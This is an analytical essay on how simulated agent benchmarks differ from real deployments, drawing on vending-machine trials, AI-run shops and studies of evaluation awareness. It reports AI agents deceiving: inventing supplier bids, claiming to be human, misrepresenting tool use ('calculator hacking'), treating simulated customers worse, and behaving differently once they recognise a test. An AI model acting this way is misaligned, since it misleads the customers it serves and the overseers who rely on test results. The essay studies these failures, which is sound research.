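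This sandbox leaves out much of a real office. The invoices are probably complete and consistent, while a real folder contains duplicates and half-finished drafts. The simulated manager answers at once and rarely loses patience. If the agent pays the bill twice, nobody loses money. The test may also end within an hour, too soon to reveal a mistake that would show up in next month's accounts. Simulated network attacks often lack an active defender. Without security staff to notice the intruder and lock it out, a successful attack shows only that the agent can break into an unmonitored network.

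Most of these omissions make the task easier, but a real manager might also notice that the agent was confused and help it.

### A vending machine in simulation

Running a small shop is one of the few jobs that agents have done both in simulation and in the real world. Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, describe the simulated version in *Vending-Bench*. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to run a vending machine. It searches the web for products and emails wholesalers, and GPT-4o writes their replies using facts about the real companies. A second agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash.

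The simulator uses an equation to calculate how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o sets a normal price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. If the normal price is $2 and the elasticity is −2, charging $2.50 (25% more) halves the sales. The simulator also adjusts sales for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of products. The score is the agent's cash plus its unsold stock, valued at wholesale prices.

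Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived and couldn't stock the machine. It then declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee continued, tried to contact the FBI. Such breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so lack of memory probably wasn't the cause.

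Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and scores the agent on its final bank balance. Suppliers may now overcharge the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. With five runs each and margins of $2,094 and $1,181, the $245 difference between the two Claude models is much too small to show which is better.

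The balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids while earning its score. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of agents that run vending machines, also measures individual operations because final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

### The same job in real offices

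In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a real shop for Anthropic's staff. The first shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad in the San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

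For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It gave the agent a web browser and a record of what each item had cost, and told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also added one agent to act as chief executive and another to design merchandise. By December 2025 there were four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Weeks that lost money had mostly stopped by then.

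It is hard to tell which change made the shop profitable. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80%, but it also tripled refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the chief executive. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent had been no better at refusing them.

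The agents still made serious mistakes. They were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee told them about the law. The shopkeeper tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage. When staff were choosing a name for the chief executive agent, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted and announced that a colleague had become the real chief executive. Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system. Futurism reports that the agent there started with $1,000 and went broke buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

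Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. None made a meaningful profit, although Andon's staff regularly stepped in. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Another wrote pages about a "nuclear" payment crisis because staff were slow to handle some refunds.

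The original simulation had already produced two of these kinds of failure:

| Failure in the real shops | In the original Vending-Bench? |
|---|---|
| Giving customers false information about their orders | Similar: the agent treated undelivered stock as delivered |
| Turning a small problem into an emergency | Yes: the agent tried to contact the FBI |
| Giving in to customers who wanted discounts or credit | No: an equation can't bargain |
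| Agreeing to an illegal contract | Not reported |
| Accepting an unsupported claim about a staff vote | No: there were no colleagues to make one |

The simulation was therefore useful for finding faults in how an agent keeps track of a long job. It did not reveal the costliest weakness, an eagerness to please customers, because it had no customers for the agent to please. Andon Labs sensibly used its experience with real machines to make *Vending-Bench 2* harder, but it can no longer use those machines as an independent check on the simulation and would need new shops for that.

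Nobody can calculate the size of the gap from these results, because they include no paired runs, and the simulated and real shops mostly used different models and tools. An ordinary shop might also do better than the real ones tested, because customers at most of the machines tried to trick the agent several times a day. Andon concedes that this may make the trials somewhat less realistic.

### A boutique and a café

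Andon's later businesses serve the public. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by an agent called Luna, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the agent received $100,000 and a company credit card, and that the rent is $7,500 a month. The annual rent is therefore $90,000, compared with $730 for the simulated machine. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna hired two people but forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day, then got one of them to come in at the last minute. An SFGate article summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that by September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

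Andon also runs a café in Stockholm. In a talk on *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) says that the café lost money under Gemini and seemed to do better after a switch to GPT-5.5. But Gemini had run it during the publicity of the café's launch, so the two models faced different conditions. When staff asked GPT-5.5 to justify the opening hours, it answered that there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. A simulator that generates demand only during opening hours would not reveal this mistake.

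The comparison still includes only a handful of real businesses, many of which use the same software and serve the same kind of customer. They can show that a failure happens, but not how often it would happen in other businesses.

### Recognising a test

Petersson also describes a simulated run in which Claude Fable considered withholding a refund because the customer was only simulated and couldn't be harmed. This is an example of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a form of the simulation-to-reality gap, because the model may behave differently in real use even if the simulation is otherwise perfect.

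The resulting error can go in either direction. A model that behaves better in tests will look too safe, while one that treats simulated customers worse than real ones will look too dangerous. If a model recognises a share a of its tests, the measured rate of bad behaviour is

a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and 1% of those it does. If it recognises a fifth of them, the measured rate is 8.2%, which is close to the 10% rate in unrecognised tests. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate is under 1.5%. But if recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, the measured rate is 10% however many it recognises. Testers therefore need evidence on how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

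There is plenty of evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the share of tests in which a model showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. One training run isn't enough to establish how common such a rise is.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or ordinary use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its behaviour, and for any reasoning about the process of overseeing the model, which they call metagaming:

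| | A separate copy called it a test | The reasoning mentioned a test | The reasoning included metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The large differences between the columns show how much the results depend on the method. The separate copy saw the whole transcript and had to answer a direct question, and it relied largely on obvious clues such as an exam-style format. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model about a test doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while answering the original prompt. Written reasoning is closer to what happened during the original answer but misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down,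 so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats it as a lower bound.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports training a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open-weight models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, but this result doesn't show that the difference affects the models' behavior.

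The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is more mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its mentions of being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave when a test tempted it to. This is fairly direct evidence of an effect, although the alteration may have changed other things too. Researchers have also deliberately trained a model to write code in one style during tests and another in ordinary use, which proves only that such a difference is possible.

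Other studies found that recognizing a test had little effect on models' behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests under the two conditions compared. In another, a model's remarks about being tested had a limited effect on what it did. It is well established that models can recognize tests, but this seems to change behavior in some models and have only a small effect in many, so a developer can't assume either result for a new model.

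### Rebuilding tests from real conversations

A model is less likely to recognise a test built from real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take a conversation between a user and an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model used. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

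The separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these rebuilt conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 99% of ordinary tests. This result shows only that the rebuilt conversations look real.

The team checked its forecasts against about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in seven (54%). The exact 95% confidence interval for 12 in 13 starts at 64%, so the method probably does better than guessing. Its advantage over the usual tests is less certain, because even if it was right in all seven cases they got right, a test for matched results gives a p-value of 0.06.

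The forecasts for GPT-5.4 did worse against a very simple baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance. Their method was more accurate than the baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Of the 11 kinds whose rate changed a lot, it was more accurate for eight. Developers most want to know about these large changes, but nobody knows before release which kinds of misbehaviour they will affect.

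The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The team attributes most of its large errors to differences between its test software and the real product, and calculates that without those differences the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. If so, better engineering could fix much of the problem.

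The method has the same weakness as a replayed drive, because the user can't react to the new reply. It is also harder to apply to agents, whose next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. For agents, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses. When a judge model was asked which of two continuations was real, it at first picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it had been at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

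Anthropic made a similar improvement to Petri, its tool for automated testing. When the simulation used real instructions, tools and code, a judge mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. In very dramatic or implausible scenarios, however, the task itself revealed that it was a test. For example, an agent may find even a perfect copy of an office unconvincing if the first email describes a huge crime.

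### What realistic tests cost in privacy

Rebuilding tests from conversations involves processing what users wrote. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying information automatically. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attachments. These exclusions mostly protect privacy, but they make the sample less representative. For example, the forecasts could miss misbehavior that occurs mainly when a model reads long contracts for companies. Outsiders also can't repeat the test, because the conversations are private.

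Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Anyone can use it, but people now ask for different things, and those who agree to publication may avoid personal subjects. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, which is a useful start for an outside auditor but a weak basis for approving a release.

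Andon Labs copies the whole history of a real business up to a chosen moment, then continues the copy in simulation, which lets it repeat a single incident many times. After a Gemini agent running one of its radio stations agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches, Andon replayed the request 25 times for each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in none. With no failures in 25 runs, a model's true failure rate could still be up to 11% (the usual 95% upper bound), and that bound applies only to this request at this station.

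Petersson reports that agents in these copies showed far fewer signs of recognising a simulation, especially in the first few turns. After that, simulated people take over and the realism may fade. The copies also contain the business's internal messages, so sharing them with outside testers could expose its staff and customers.

### Too few long tasks

Realistic surroundings don't help if the tasks are too short. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. It estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

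Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites a report in The Decoder. If a model solves three of those five, the exact interval for its success rate on these tasks runs from 15% to 95%. One more success or failure can move the curve a long way. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Repeating the same tasks would not help much, as with AISI's six long exercises.

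Long tasks are expensive to make because METR has to know how long each one takes a skilled person. At the $150 an hour it paid programmers in its 2025 trial, timing three people on one 40-hour task would cost $18,000. Doing this for thirty such tasks would cost $540,000, excluding the cost of running models on them.

METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* calls the expanded set "nearly saturated" and says longer tasks are needed. In August 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed version 1.1 as current. In April 2026, METR published early results from a separate set, MirrorCode, which includes coding tasks that would take a person weeks. Agents completed some of them, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. This is good evidence that agents can finish some very long jobs, but MirrorCode contains only coding tasks, so it can't replace a varied set.

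*Vending-Bench 2* doesn't fill the gap either, even though it simulates a whole year. In the original version, a person completed 67 simulated days in five hours. The test is long because it requires thousands of small decisions, whereas METR's longest tasks would each take a skilled person days.
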